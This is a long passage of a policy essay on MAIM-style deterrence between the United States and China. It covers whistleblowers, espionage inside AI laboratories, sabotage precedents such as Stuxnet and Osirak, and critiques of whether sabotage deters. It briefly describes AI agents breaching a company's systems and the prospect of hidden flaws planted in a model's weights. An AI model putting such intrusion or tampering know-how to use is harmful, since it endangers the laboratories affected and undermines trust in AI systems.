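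The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2, 2026. They protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff, including, in some circumstances, those who go public after the authorities fail to act. The EU's AI Office takes anonymous reports directly, which makes it the closest thing in AI to Rotblat's international authority. However, the AI Act excludes military and national security systems, which rival states would most want to know about. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors nationwide.

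These laws were written for employees reporting to their own country's authorities. An American engineer who told China that a laboratory had begun an intelligence recursion could be fired and prosecuted, even if the report was true and meant to prevent an attack. Rotblat's proposal would have protected that engineer, but only by replacing the current idea of loyalty to one's country.

Informants can be punished severely even in democracies. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who described Israel's nuclear weapons program to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison after Israeli agents abducted him from Rome. The danger is greater in China, where courts can impose the death penalty for passing secrets abroad. A 2023 revision of China's counterespionage law widened the range of documents and data covered, and in March 2025 the country's security ministry announced a death sentence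 for a former engineer who had sold secret material to foreign agencies. A journalist who publishes an accurate detail may expose its source, because only a few people in a small research team would have known it.

Rotblat thought that a few reports from brave people would be enough to start an investigation, and that a treaty could make reporting safer by putting international monitoring offices inside each country. Without such offices, China would probably learn much more from American insiders than the United States would from Chinese ones. Governments might see that imbalance as a reason to silence their employees.

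### Decoys, tips and targets

Governments and activists can steer public investigators by choosing what to tell them. In February 2015, during negotiations over Iran's nuclear program, the exile group that had exposed Natanz announced that it had found another secret enrichment plant, in Tehran. Lewis and other analysts checked the claim against public material and found that the group's photograph of a supposed radiation-proof door came from an Iranian safe company's website, and that the building seemed to belong to a firm that made identity cards. The group's record on Natanz made the new claim easier to believe, but anyone could test it, unlike Curveball's story about Iraq.

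A government could try to fool AI analysts too. It could install unneeded cooling equipment to look stronger, or choose a design without visible fans to look weaker. It can also restrict the supply of pictures, as the Pentagon did in October 2001 when it bought exclusive rights to one company's satellite images of Afghanistan during the American bombing. Analysts also need skill as well as pictures to check another team's work. The Federation of American Scientists points out that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own data center model to companies.

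Public evidence also helps saboteurs. To let others check its estimates, Epoch AI identifies the chillers, turbines and substations at some of the largest sites, much the same equipment an attacker would want to disable. The American and Chinese governments probably have better pictures already, so publication is more useful to a weaker state or a terrorist group. Analysts could publish only a site's total power and leave out its layout, but then others would have to trust the estimate, much as they do an intelligence agency's.

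## Why spying on an AI laboratory can look like preparing an attack

Spying from inside a laboratory's network reveals the most about an AI project, but it is also the kind of spying most likely to alarm the country that discovers it. Unlike a satellite photographing a data center, a spy with access to the network could often damage what they are observing.

### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) described the general problem that many steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also threaten Germany's colonies and trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British concluded that it could only be for attacking them.

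Jervis thought the security dilemma would nearly disappear if states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress can keep an army out but can't invade anyone, so a country with little else is not much of a threat. The dilemma is also milder for a state that could survive a surprise, because it can wait to see what its rival does. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence won't feel it has time to wait, and may react to early and ambiguous signs.

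### The cybersecurity dilemma

Hacking has its own version of the problem, which Ben Buchanan, a political scientist who later advised the Biden White House on AI, set out in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). He notes that preparing a serious cyberattack takes time. Hackers have to get into the target network, learn how it works and write code for it, and they sometimes test the code on a replica. A state that wants the option of attacking in a war therefore has to break in during peacetime. Kello (2017), in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, gives the example of Nitro Zeus, an American operation against Iran. While diplomats tried to negotiate limits on Iran's nuclear program, American hackers broke into the country's air defenses, transportation and financial systems in case the talks failed.

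States also break into foreign networks to defend themselves. The NSA once broke into computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned whom they had attacked, whom they planned to attack next and what tools they had. Kello points out that a government can watch troop movements by satellite, but can judge a rival's hacking abilities only from deep inside the rival's networks.

An intruder needs much the same access to spy on a network as to attack it. Buchanan notes that the attackers who erased data at Sony and at the oil company Aramco needed no more access than a defensive intrusion would have given them. A victim who finds an intruder therefore can't be sure what the intruder wants, and even a harmless purpose could change the next day. A cautious government will prepare for the worst. It may also break into the intruder's networks to learn more, and then the other side can't be sure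 of that government's purpose either.

According to Buchanan, whether a victim expects an attack depends on how far it trusts the intruder, how important the network is and how dangerous it considers hacking in general. If a superpower's main rival hacked one of its leading AI laboratories, all three factors would make the superpower more likely to expect an attack.

### How states have reacted

So far, governments have usually reacted mildly to being hacked. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a collection of reviews of Buchanan's book, the political scientist Jon Lindsay observed that states hit by hackers had done nothing, imposed sanctions or retaliated quietly. He suggested that intruders also have a reason to hold back, because sabotaging a network reveals how they got in and can lose them a source of information that may have taken years to develop.

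Later cases mostly support Lindsay. In December 2020 American companies and agencies discovered that Russian spies had got into their networks through software made by SolarWinds. Senator Dick Durbin called it virtually a declaration of war, but the United States responded with sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers, whom they call Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so they could disrupt them in a crisis. The government removed malicious code from hundreds of routers and warned utilities, but did not use force. According to the Cato Institute, even sabotage did not lead to escalation when the United States used cyber operations against North Korean missile tests, though the operations failed to stop the missile program.

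Buchanan replied that officials do sometimes misread intrusions. In February 1998, while the United States was threatening to bomb Iraq, hackers broke into American military networks. Senior officials feared that Saddam Hussein was preparing a crippling attack. The hackers were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old who had done it for fun.

Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, found that no state had answered another state's cyberattack with armed force, and that hacking could calm a dispute. In June 2019 President Trump called off airstrikes on Iran that might have killed about 150 people and allowed a cyberattack instead, and Iran did not respond violently. But they warned that this calming effect could reverse in an acute crisis. Cyberattacks work best as a surprise, so a government that thinks war is likely anyway has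 a reason to use them early.

The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary times. There is little evidence either way about severe crises between nuclear powers, because there have hardly been any since hacking became important. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, still called the escalation question one of the most debated in the field.

### One intrusion, three uses

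An agency that broke into an AI laboratory to judge its progress would want experiment results, logs of AI agents and records of how the company allocates its chips. If it reached these through a senior engineer's account, it could probably also copy model weights, and it might be able to change or stop a training run.

Investigators can sometimes work out what an intruder intended. A very large outgoing transfer suggests theft, and altered training code suggests sabotage. But an intruder who has changed nothing may be waiting to act. American agencies judged that Volt Typhoon was preparing for disruption partly because many of its targets held little worth stealing. Nearly everything at an AI laboratory is worth stealing, so the same reasoning wouldn't work there.

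The danger a spy poses to a training run also depends on which part of the network they have reached. A spy who reads staff messages threatens the run less than one who has access to the computers running it. But a spy looking for evidence of an intelligence recursion will often end up close to the systems a saboteur would target.

MAIM makes this worse than in Buchanan's account, where the intruder may be purely defensive and the victim's fear may be mistaken. Under MAIM, a state watches a rival's laboratory to decide whether and how to sabotage it, so a victim who suspected preparations for an attack would often be right. The spying government couldn't honestly promise that it was only watching. It could promise to attack only if the laboratory crossed a red line, but that wouldn't reassure the victim much if the two governments disagreed about where the line was.

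### Finding an intruder during a crisis

Suppose that an American laboratory finds Chinese hackers in its training network. In ordinary times, American officials might think there was a 10 percent chance that the hackers were preparing sabotage, but during a confrontation over Taiwan they might think it was 50 percent (all the numbers here are invented). Investigators then discover that the hackers could have altered the training software. Hackers preparing sabotage are twice as likely to have this ability as hackers who are only spying, so the chance of sabotage rises to 18 percent in ordinary times and 67 percent in the crisis. Officials could therefore reason correctly from the same evidence and stay calm in ordinary times but become alarmed in a crisis.

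Each side would then have to interpret what the other did:

| Event | What American officials might infer | What Chinese officials might infer |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory removes the hackers and disconnects its training network | The project is safe, unless the hackers have another way in | The Americans may be hiding an intelligence recursion |
| American agencies hack a Chinese agency to learn what it took | This is ordinary self-defense | The United States may be preparing its own attack |
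| Chinese hackers become more active in other laboratories | The sabotage has begun | This may be the last chance to see what the Americans are doing |

The last row reflects a point Rebecca Slayton made in her review of Buchanan's book. An intruder can't count on keeping its access, because the longer it waits, the more likely it is that someone will notice it or that a routine software change will lock it out. Losing access to one laboratory would make it seem more urgent to use the access it still has to others. Lindsay's argument that spies protect their sources is also weaker here, because a source is worth less if the project it reports on may soon succeed.

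Discovery could also have a calming effect. Lindsay suggests that a victim who learns how deeply a rival has penetrated its systems may decide to make concessions. MAIM's proponents could welcome that, because a developer that finds foreign hackers near its training run has good evidence that the threat of sabotage is real. But the developer will also close the gap the hackers used, which may leave the rival less able to carry out the threat.

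A private company would probably discover the intruder before its government did. Its managers might assume the intruder was an ordinary thief and delay reporting the intrusion to protect the share price, or they might publicly accuse China before officials had decided what to do.

### Whether theft speeds up the race

Arnold worries in AI Frontiers that spies who monitor a project will also steal from it. Soviet espionage in the 1940s is a precedent. The first Soviet atomic bomb, in 1949, copied an American design, and the historian David Holloway judged that without espionage the Soviets would have needed until 1951 or 1952 to build one.

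Stolen weights could be more useful than stolen blueprints because the thief can run the model immediately. If the model can do AI research, the thief can run copies of it as researchers, but only as many as its chips can support. The need for chips is a serious limit for China. *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith's testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, cites an estimate that Huawei may produce only 1 or 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

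A copied model doesn't advance the frontier by itself, so its effect on the race depends on how both sides respond. A leader whose margin shrinks may cut safety testing or begin a recursion sooner, and a follower that was too far behind to try may join in. But a company that expects its work to be stolen has less reason to spend billions on it, and a rival that can copy a project has less reason to attack it. The pressure to race is probably the stronger effect while governments see AI as a matter of national security. Feith, for example, would respond to Chinese theft by protecting American laboratories better while building data centers faster.

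A spy agency could avoid speeding up the race by taking only evidence of progress, not the weights or training methods, but its victim would have no way of knowing that the agency had taken nothing else.

### How exposed the laboratories are

On July 21, 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies were doing too little to protect AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies. Buchanan, also a witness, said that counterintelligence now had to cover many more private companies. The White House had told security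 agencies to help protect advanced AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence program for AI, as it had for quantum technology.

Feith, who testified later, gave the example of Leon Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He had taken more than 2,000 pages of Google's internal AI documents while quietly setting up a company in China.

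Copying a model doesn't always require a break-in. In April 2026 the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distill American models, and in September the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued the joint warning that Townsend reported. The copiers only pose as customers and get no access to the laboratory's network, so the victim has no reason to mistake distillation for preparation for sabotage. Distillation also reveals little about unreleased models, which a worried government would most want to know about.

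In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and had not reached model weights, source code or conversations. A foreign agency could still learn a lot about a company's progress from internal messages. If Anthropic had found the agents during a crisis, before it knew whose they were, it might have suspected a foreign government, as happened with the teenagers of 1998.

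On October 9, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested*. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A hidden microphone is less ambiguous than a network intrusion because it can't damage a training run, but an employee willing to plant one might also be willing to commit sabotage.

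Some of the evidence may overstate the problem. Slayton notes that agencies seeking money and companies selling security both benefit from alarm about hacking. Cathedral is a security company, and the former officials were asking for more resources. The Ding verdict is stronger evidence, because prosecutors had to prove the theft to a jury.

### China's denials and accusations

China routinely denies hacking American targets and calls the United States an empire of hacking. It publicly dismissed Volt Typhoon as an American invention. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had made remarks that the Americans took as an admission and a warning about Taiwan. If the Americans understood them correctly, China was using its access to their networks as a threat.

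China also makes accusations. When DeepSeek reported large cyberattacks on its services in January 2025, Chinese state media said they came from American internet addresses, though an address doesn't show who ordered an attack.

The accusation closest to Buchanan's argument came in October 2025. China's Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had hacked the phones of staff at the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time, and then attacked the center's network. Telecommunications, banks and power grids depend on accurate time, and the ministry accused the NSA of preparing to disable the timing system. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA was preparing sabotage, was only collecting information, or never broke in at all.

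### Protection and visibility

Better security would stop thieves from copying a laboratory's models and saboteurs from ruining them. It would also stop a rival from seeing that the laboratory had not begun an intelligence recursion. Feith treats keeping Chinese spies out as simply a gain for the United States. But Beijing would lose sight of projects it fears at about the time they became most dangerous, and Chinese officials might assume the worst.

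A laboratory can ease this conflict by protecting some things more than others. A rival looking for reassurance needs to know roughly how the laboratory uses its chips and how far it has automated its research. It doesn't need the weights or the ability to change a training run. The laboratory could guard its weights and training runs closely and publish figures on chip use and automation. But a government that had lost its spies would have trouble checking those figures and little reason to believe a laboratory that stood to gain from lying.

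A rival has less cause for alarm if laboratories tighten security gradually and explain it as a defense against criminals than if one of them suddenly cuts itself off in the middle of a promising project. Narrow measures also preserve more ordinary contact. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reported on a House hearing in June 2026 at which John Yang, who leads a civil rights group for Asian Americans, argued against treating all students and researchers of Chinese descent as suspects. "We should use a scalpel, not a sledgehammer," he said. Open scientific exchange gives each country a lawful view of some of the other's work, though not of its secret projects.

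### Proposed remedies

Governments could agree to limit what their spies do. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Chinese intrusions at American companies fell for a time, but the decline had begun before the agreement, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The agreement also did not cover spying for national security, and either government could say that a frontier model is a security matter.

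A rule for AI laboratories might let spies look but forbid them to alter anything or leave behind the means to do so. Victims could partly check compliance by examining what an intruder had done. But MAIM requires states to be ready to sabotage a rival's project at short notice, and preparing a cyberattack usually involves work inside the project's networks beforehand. States that followed the rule would have to give up some of that readiness.

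Hotlines are cheap and would help most when the intruder is a criminal or a prankster, since a government could ask its rival before blaming it. They are less useful when the rival is responsible, because it can deny the intrusion or refuse to answer. In February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Buchanan recommends stronger basic defenses, more trust between the leading powers, and signals of good intentions that require some sacrifice, such as disclosing software flaws that a state could have used for hacking. Basic defenses are the easiest of these for an AI company to adopt. They would keep out many amateurs, leaving officials with fewer intrusions to misread, but any intruder who did get in would look more like a foreign government.

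States could also separate the units that spy from the units that attack. The United States put its Cyber Command under the head of the NSA in 2010, and President Obama later proposed giving the two separate leaders. Separation would do little to reassure a victim, who can't easily tell which unit broke in and knows that spies can hand their access to someone else. It might do more good inside the spying government, where a leader who wanted to attack would have to order the spies to hand over their access, and they could argue against losing a good source.

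## How far sabotage could stop an AI project, and whether the threat deters

A government that finds a dangerous AI project abroad may try to sabotage it and fail. Whether the fear of sabotage would have kept the rival from starting is a separate question, because a rival might give up a project that sabotage would only have slowed, or pursue one that sabotage could ruin. Past attacks on nuclear programs are decent evidence of what sabotage can stop, but weaker evidence of what it deters.

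### Stuxnet

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant, Albright, Brannan and Walrond inferred from IAEA reports in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010). That was a little over a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Up to 10 percent of centrifuges of this type normally broke each year, but this time about a year's worth broke within a few months. Albright and his coauthors thought the Stuxnet worm was a reasonable explanation but couldn't confirm it.

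Over the same months, the plant's output of enriched uranium rose but stayed well below what the machines should have produced, so Iran may have lost some output. Estimates of the delay depend on how fast one thinks Iran would have enriched uranium without the worm. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, and that other experts doubted this. The Cato Institute quotes Jon Lindsay's judgment that Stuxnet caused "only a temporary slow-down" at best, and notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

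Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argued that the Stuxnet attack may have helped Iran. She found no setback to the nuclear program in the period she studied. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes two further reasons, that the Iranians became more careful about protecting their plants and that the rest of the world relaxed because it believed the program was in trouble. Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium might have grown faster without the worm, so its growth doesn't show that the worm had no effect. But her point about protection applies directly to AI, because a laboratory that discovers sabotage will look for the weakness that allowed it.

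### Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it started up, and Iraq never rebuilt it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting toward a weapons option without a firm program, and that the attack led it to start a secret one. Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead it. The Iraqis turned from the reactor to enriching uranium, which was slower and harder but easier to hide, and ten years later they were close to being able to make a bomb. American agencies missed this calutron effort before the Gulf War.

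Defenders of the strike answer that Saddam would have wanted a bomb anyway and that Israel gained a decade. Even if they are right, the strike replaced a reactor that inspectors visited with a program that nobody outside Iraq could see. A similar result would be bad for MAIM, which depends on rivals still being able to see each other's projects after the first attack.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. Before the attack, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. The two countries attacked again from February 28, 2026, and by May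 the estimate had not changed. The new American strikes had mostly targeted conventional forces, and some analysts thought few nuclear targets remained that bombs could easily destroy.

The strikes therefore added roughly six months to the time Iran would need, though such estimates are uncertain. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports that before the June strikes, American analysts expected Iran to need at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon, while Israel's Mossad thought it could make a crude device in 15 days.

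The delay is short because the uranium probably survived. Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs after further enrichment, and nobody outside Iran has verified its location since the bombing. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). According to one assessment, 265 to 287 kilograms are in the buried tunnels at Isfahan, and American agencies reportedly believe Iranians can still reach that material.

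The strikes achieved more if measured by how long Iran has gone without rebuilding. The Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged sites since June 2025. Those sixteen months are much longer than the technical delay. Iran may see little point in repairing plants that its enemies would bomb again, which would be deterrence by denial, though a country at war has other reasons not to rebuild.

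A sabotaged program may also be continuing somewhere else. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's admission in November 2026 that it still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran has kept inspectors out of every bombed site since the strikes. The attackers wrecked the plants they knew about but lost their best means of finding others.

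### What carries over to AI

Data centers and enrichment plants are both large, expensive and slow to replace, but their products are small enough to carry away. Unlike Iran, AI developers can also copy their product, so any code, data and weights saved elsewhere would survive a strike on the building. The developer would still need chips to continue, much as Iran needs centrifuges to enrich its uranium further.

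Saved copies also limit the damage from a corrupted training run. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to the last good version. They would lose the work done since the damage began, plus the time it took to investigate. If someone corrupts a 100-day run on day 60, engineers who notice within five days lose about five days of training, while those who notice only at the end lose 40.

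Backups are less useful against doubts about whether a model has been tampered with. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then not trust the model with military work. A false claim would take almost no effort to make and would be hard to disprove, since nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and certify that they contain nothing hidden.

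AI chips are spread across many sites. Colossus 2 is the largest of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database and accounts for about 8 percent of their total power. Losing it would hurt its owner far more than that figure suggests, but the owner could rent computing power elsewhere. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that developers can rebuild data centers and move training to other facilities, and that newer methods allow training across several sites at once. MIRI thinks that even a worm as capable as Stuxnet would only slow AI development, because it would face different kinds of hardware run by different organizations, any of which could switch off the power.

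Players in two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, often had the United States and China covertly sabotage each other's AI projects. According to the MIRI essay, both sides usually continued more slowly, and its author had yet to see a game in which espionage, hacking or even missile strikes halted AI development. The author acknowledges that this is a small sample. Games also reflect what their designers and players already believe about sabotage.

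AI is more vulnerable than this suggests, for two reasons. Iran had replacement centrifuges available, whereas AI chips come from a few factories, so a developer that lost a great many might wait a long time for more. A delay can also matter more in AI. An extra six months did little to change Iran's position, but recent estimates of China's lag behind American models mostly fall between three and eight months, so a six-month setback might erase an American lead. That would help a rival afraid of being dominated, but it would not reduce the risk of losing control of AI if the rival then built the same system itself.

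Delaney estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that MAIM correctly describes what will happen. He multiplies three guesses: 70 percent that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it, 60 percent that it will then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and 60 percent that the United States will then back down. The first two guesses imply a 42 percent chance of the delay. He is thus fairly optimistic that sabotage could slow a project, but less so that it would get a government to stop.

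### MIRI's test for deterrence

The MIRI essay draws on Michael Mazarr's work on deterrence to set out seven conditions that a threat has to meet. It appeared in MIRI's series of single-author pieces, and Hendrycks and Khoja credit its main arguments to David Abecassis, so the seven conditions and Abecassis's objections are one critique. Wildeford and Delaney make a separate critique that overlaps with it a good deal.

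For the threat to deter, a rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line. MAIM's example of a red line is intelligence recursion, and both critiques object that a developer could approach it by "salami slicing", taking steps each too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that AI abilities advance together. A company trying only to build a better programming model will probably also get one that is better at AI research, and it may improve that model further after training in ways it did not foresee. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that earlier red lines can be adopted if recursion proves too late, which is sensible but moves toward MIRI's own proposal.

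*The deterring state can monitor the red line.* MIRI considers this argument circular, because states need inspections to know when to carry out the threat of sabotage, but the threat is supposed to give them the leverage to demand inspections. The only way out MIRI sees is for a state to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI until its rival allows inspections, and it expects states to resist that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states would prefer mutual visibility to an all-out race, and that they can start with the espionage they already do. States could get around the circularity if crude intelligence is enough for a first threat and better access follows. In Iran, though, access got worse after the attacks. American analysts also concluded in July 2026 that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence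 Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). Stopping a government from rebuilding something seems to be easier than making it let inspectors in.

*The deterring state can communicate the red line clearly.* Wildeford and Delaney compare AI with the nuclear case, in which a missile launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja deny that red lines need to be exact, and Delaney's later review of the debate gives a good example in their support. Nobody knows precisely what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but this vague threat still produces caution, since Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. But a company automating its research bit by bit, unlike a pilot who knows whose airspace the plane is in, may honestly believe that it is still far from the line.

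The threat deters only if the rival believes that the attack would work. MIRI objects that MAIM relies on deterrence by denial, which requires making the rival's project nearly certain to fail, while the available sabotage would mostly delay it. To compensate, a state could threaten to punish the rival by attacking assets outside the AI project, but such threats are more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is useful in itself, partly because the rival has to spend research money on protection.

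*The rival believes that the deterring state would really do it.* Wildeford and Delaney doubt this condition most, because the threat of retaliation can deter the attack. They cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might accept the risk of American domination rather than attack and risk nuclear war. They also point out that governments now regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data center as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such norms to change once officials understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. MIRI concedes that small attacks could gradually convince a rival that larger ones might follow.

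The last two conditions are that *the threatened loss outweighs what the rival could gain* and that *the rival responds to losses and gains*. Simple arithmetic helps in assessing both.

### When racing pays

Let *s* be the chance that sabotage stops a project, *G* the gain from winning the race, and *K* the cost of being stopped, with holding back counted as zero. A government that goes by expected value will race if

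(1 − *s*)*G* > *sK*

which is the same as *s* < *G*/(*G* + *K*). The threat deters only if sabotage is more likely to succeed than that fraction.

| Gain from winning | Chance of success that sabotage needs in order to deter |
|---|---|
| Equal to the cost of being stopped | 50% |
| 4 times the cost | 80% |
| 9 times the cost | 90% |
| 99 times the cost | 99% |

This is awkward for MAIM, because its proponents argue that superintelligence could bring total and lasting dominance. A larger gain, *G*, gives a rival more reason to sabotage the project, but it also makes the threat of sabotage less of a deterrent. If the gain is nine times the cost, *K*, and sabotage works 80 percent of the time, racing is still worth *K* on average (0.2 × 9*K* − 0.8*K*).

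*K* may also be small. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues that halting a program leaves a state essentially no better off than having it sabotaged, since it loses the program either way. *K* includes only what a state loses by trying and failing compared with never trying, such as wasted money and damaged buildings. In the example, *K* would have to be 2.25 times as large for the threat to deter. Sabotage alone may not raise it that much, which is why MIRI expects MAIM to shift from denial toward punishment. A state could in theory threaten punishment even for a project that succeeds, but it would be threatening a rival that had just acquired superintelligence.

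Repeated attempts make the world more likely to end up with superintelligence. If sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping each attempt, it will stop three in a row only 51 percent of the time. Repetition doesn't change whether racing is worthwhile on average, though, if each attempt costs the same and has the same chance of success.

Real governments don't just maximize expected value, and MIRI grants that risk aversion helps MAIM. Suppose leaders think a prize nine times as large is only three times as good, because being moderately powerful already gives them most of what they want. In the example they would hold back, since 0.2 × 3 is less than 0.8. Fear of losing control of the AI also helps to deter them. If leaders think that winning has a 30 percent chance of ending in a disaster as bad as victory is good, the gain falls from 9*K* to 3.6*K*, and sabotage needs a success rate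 of only about 78 percent to deter them. Convincing a government that superintelligence is dangerous may therefore deter it as much as considerably improving its rivals' ability to attack.

But the inequality assumes that holding back is safe. A government that expects its rival to race in secret may think that restraint would probably leave it dominated, so caution itself might lead it to race. MIRI also notes that private companies do most AI development. A state may let them go ahead for fear that interfering would spoil its chance of winning, even if it would never have started such a project itself. A government can also change the odds. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to accepting MAIM in which the United States would harden its projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM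 without strong coordination.

Hendrycks and Khoja give a better reply than their defense of delay when they say that threats aimed at especially risky methods could push a determined rival toward safer ones. The threat only has to make recursion a worse bet than the alternative, even if racing is still worthwhile on average. Suppose a slower method with people in charge would bring a gain of 5*K*, and rivals would stop such a project only 20 percent of the time. With no sabotage at all, the developer prefers recursion, 9*K* to 5*K*. With sabotage, recursion is worth *K* on average and the slower method 3.8*K*, so the developer switches. These numbers are invented, but the argument holds even if they change quite a lot. It does require saboteurs to tell the two methods apart and leave the safer one mostly alone, because the developer has no reason to switch if they attack both equally often.

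### Earlier red lines

MIRI would prefer to draw the red line much earlier, when a country starts making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centers. States would then use deterrence to prevent advanced AI development altogether, whereas MAIM tries to steer it once it is under way. An outsider can see a chip factory or a large data center without knowing anything about the research inside. Denial would also be easier, because a factory can't be restored from a backup copy. The value of an early red line depends heavily on how long a country would need to make its own AI chips or build a data center. Barnett and Scher list both among the questions that researchers still have to answer.

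The essay admits that such a regime would delay other benefits of AI. In the inequality, the loss from holding back would no longer be zero, because a country that complied would give up much of an ordinary industry along with the dangerous research. The threat would have to outweigh that loss too. The attacker's will might also be weaker. A government seems more likely to strike a project it believes is about to produce superintelligence than a factory that supplies chips for phones and hospitals. Since developers have already built dozens of very large data centers, states would have to forbid further growth or demand that some existing sites shut down.

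MIRI suggests combining threats with inducements, such as a credible promise to share the benefits of AI, so that a country would lose less by complying. It also asks, but doesn't answer, why states aren't already sabotaging each other's AI, apart from export controls. American controls on chip exports to China act at the early stage MIRI favors. They have made large projects harder for Chinese companies, but they restrict only one side, and DeepSeek still caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model within months.

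## How sabotage could escalate into war

Sabotage that only delays an AI project leaves its owner able to retaliate. But Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, sees strong historical evidence that wars seldom start purely by accident. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that the AI race would cause a war only if leaders had some new motive for using force and decided that using it was a good idea. Sabotage could push them toward that decision in several ways.

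### Retaliation and targets outside AI

Suppose Chinese hackers wreck an American training run and American officials are confident they know who did it. The obvious response is to wreck a Chinese run. Mueller doubts that threatening this would deter much, since a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own project to stop the leader's. He compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen. To deter another attack, the victim would therefore have to threaten something the attacker values more than its AI, such as its ports or banks.

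Under MAIM, an attacker whose sabotage fails could also threaten assets unrelated to AI, which is the top rung of the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Attacker and victim would then both have a reason to widen the conflict, and each would probably see its own threat as a measured response to the other's.

A threat to attack a country's ports over a ruined training run is hard to believe, and the ways of making it more believable are dangerous. Mueller mentions making public commitments that would be politically damaging to abandon, and placing likely targets near civilians so that an attack on them would seem more likely to escalate. Placing targets near civilians might make an attack less likely, but any attack that did happen would be much worse. Hendrycks advises the opposite, building data centers in remote places.

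Mueller expects nuclear weapons to discourage large strikes on either superpower's AI industry. He also thinks subtle attacks below some threshold carry little risk of a nuclear response, though nobody can be sure in advance where that threshold lies. Even open fighting between nuclear powers can stop well short of nuclear use. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts how India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan in May 2025, in a conflict that lasted only days. But neither government thought the other was about to become permanently dominant.

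### Malfunctions and attacks without a state behind them

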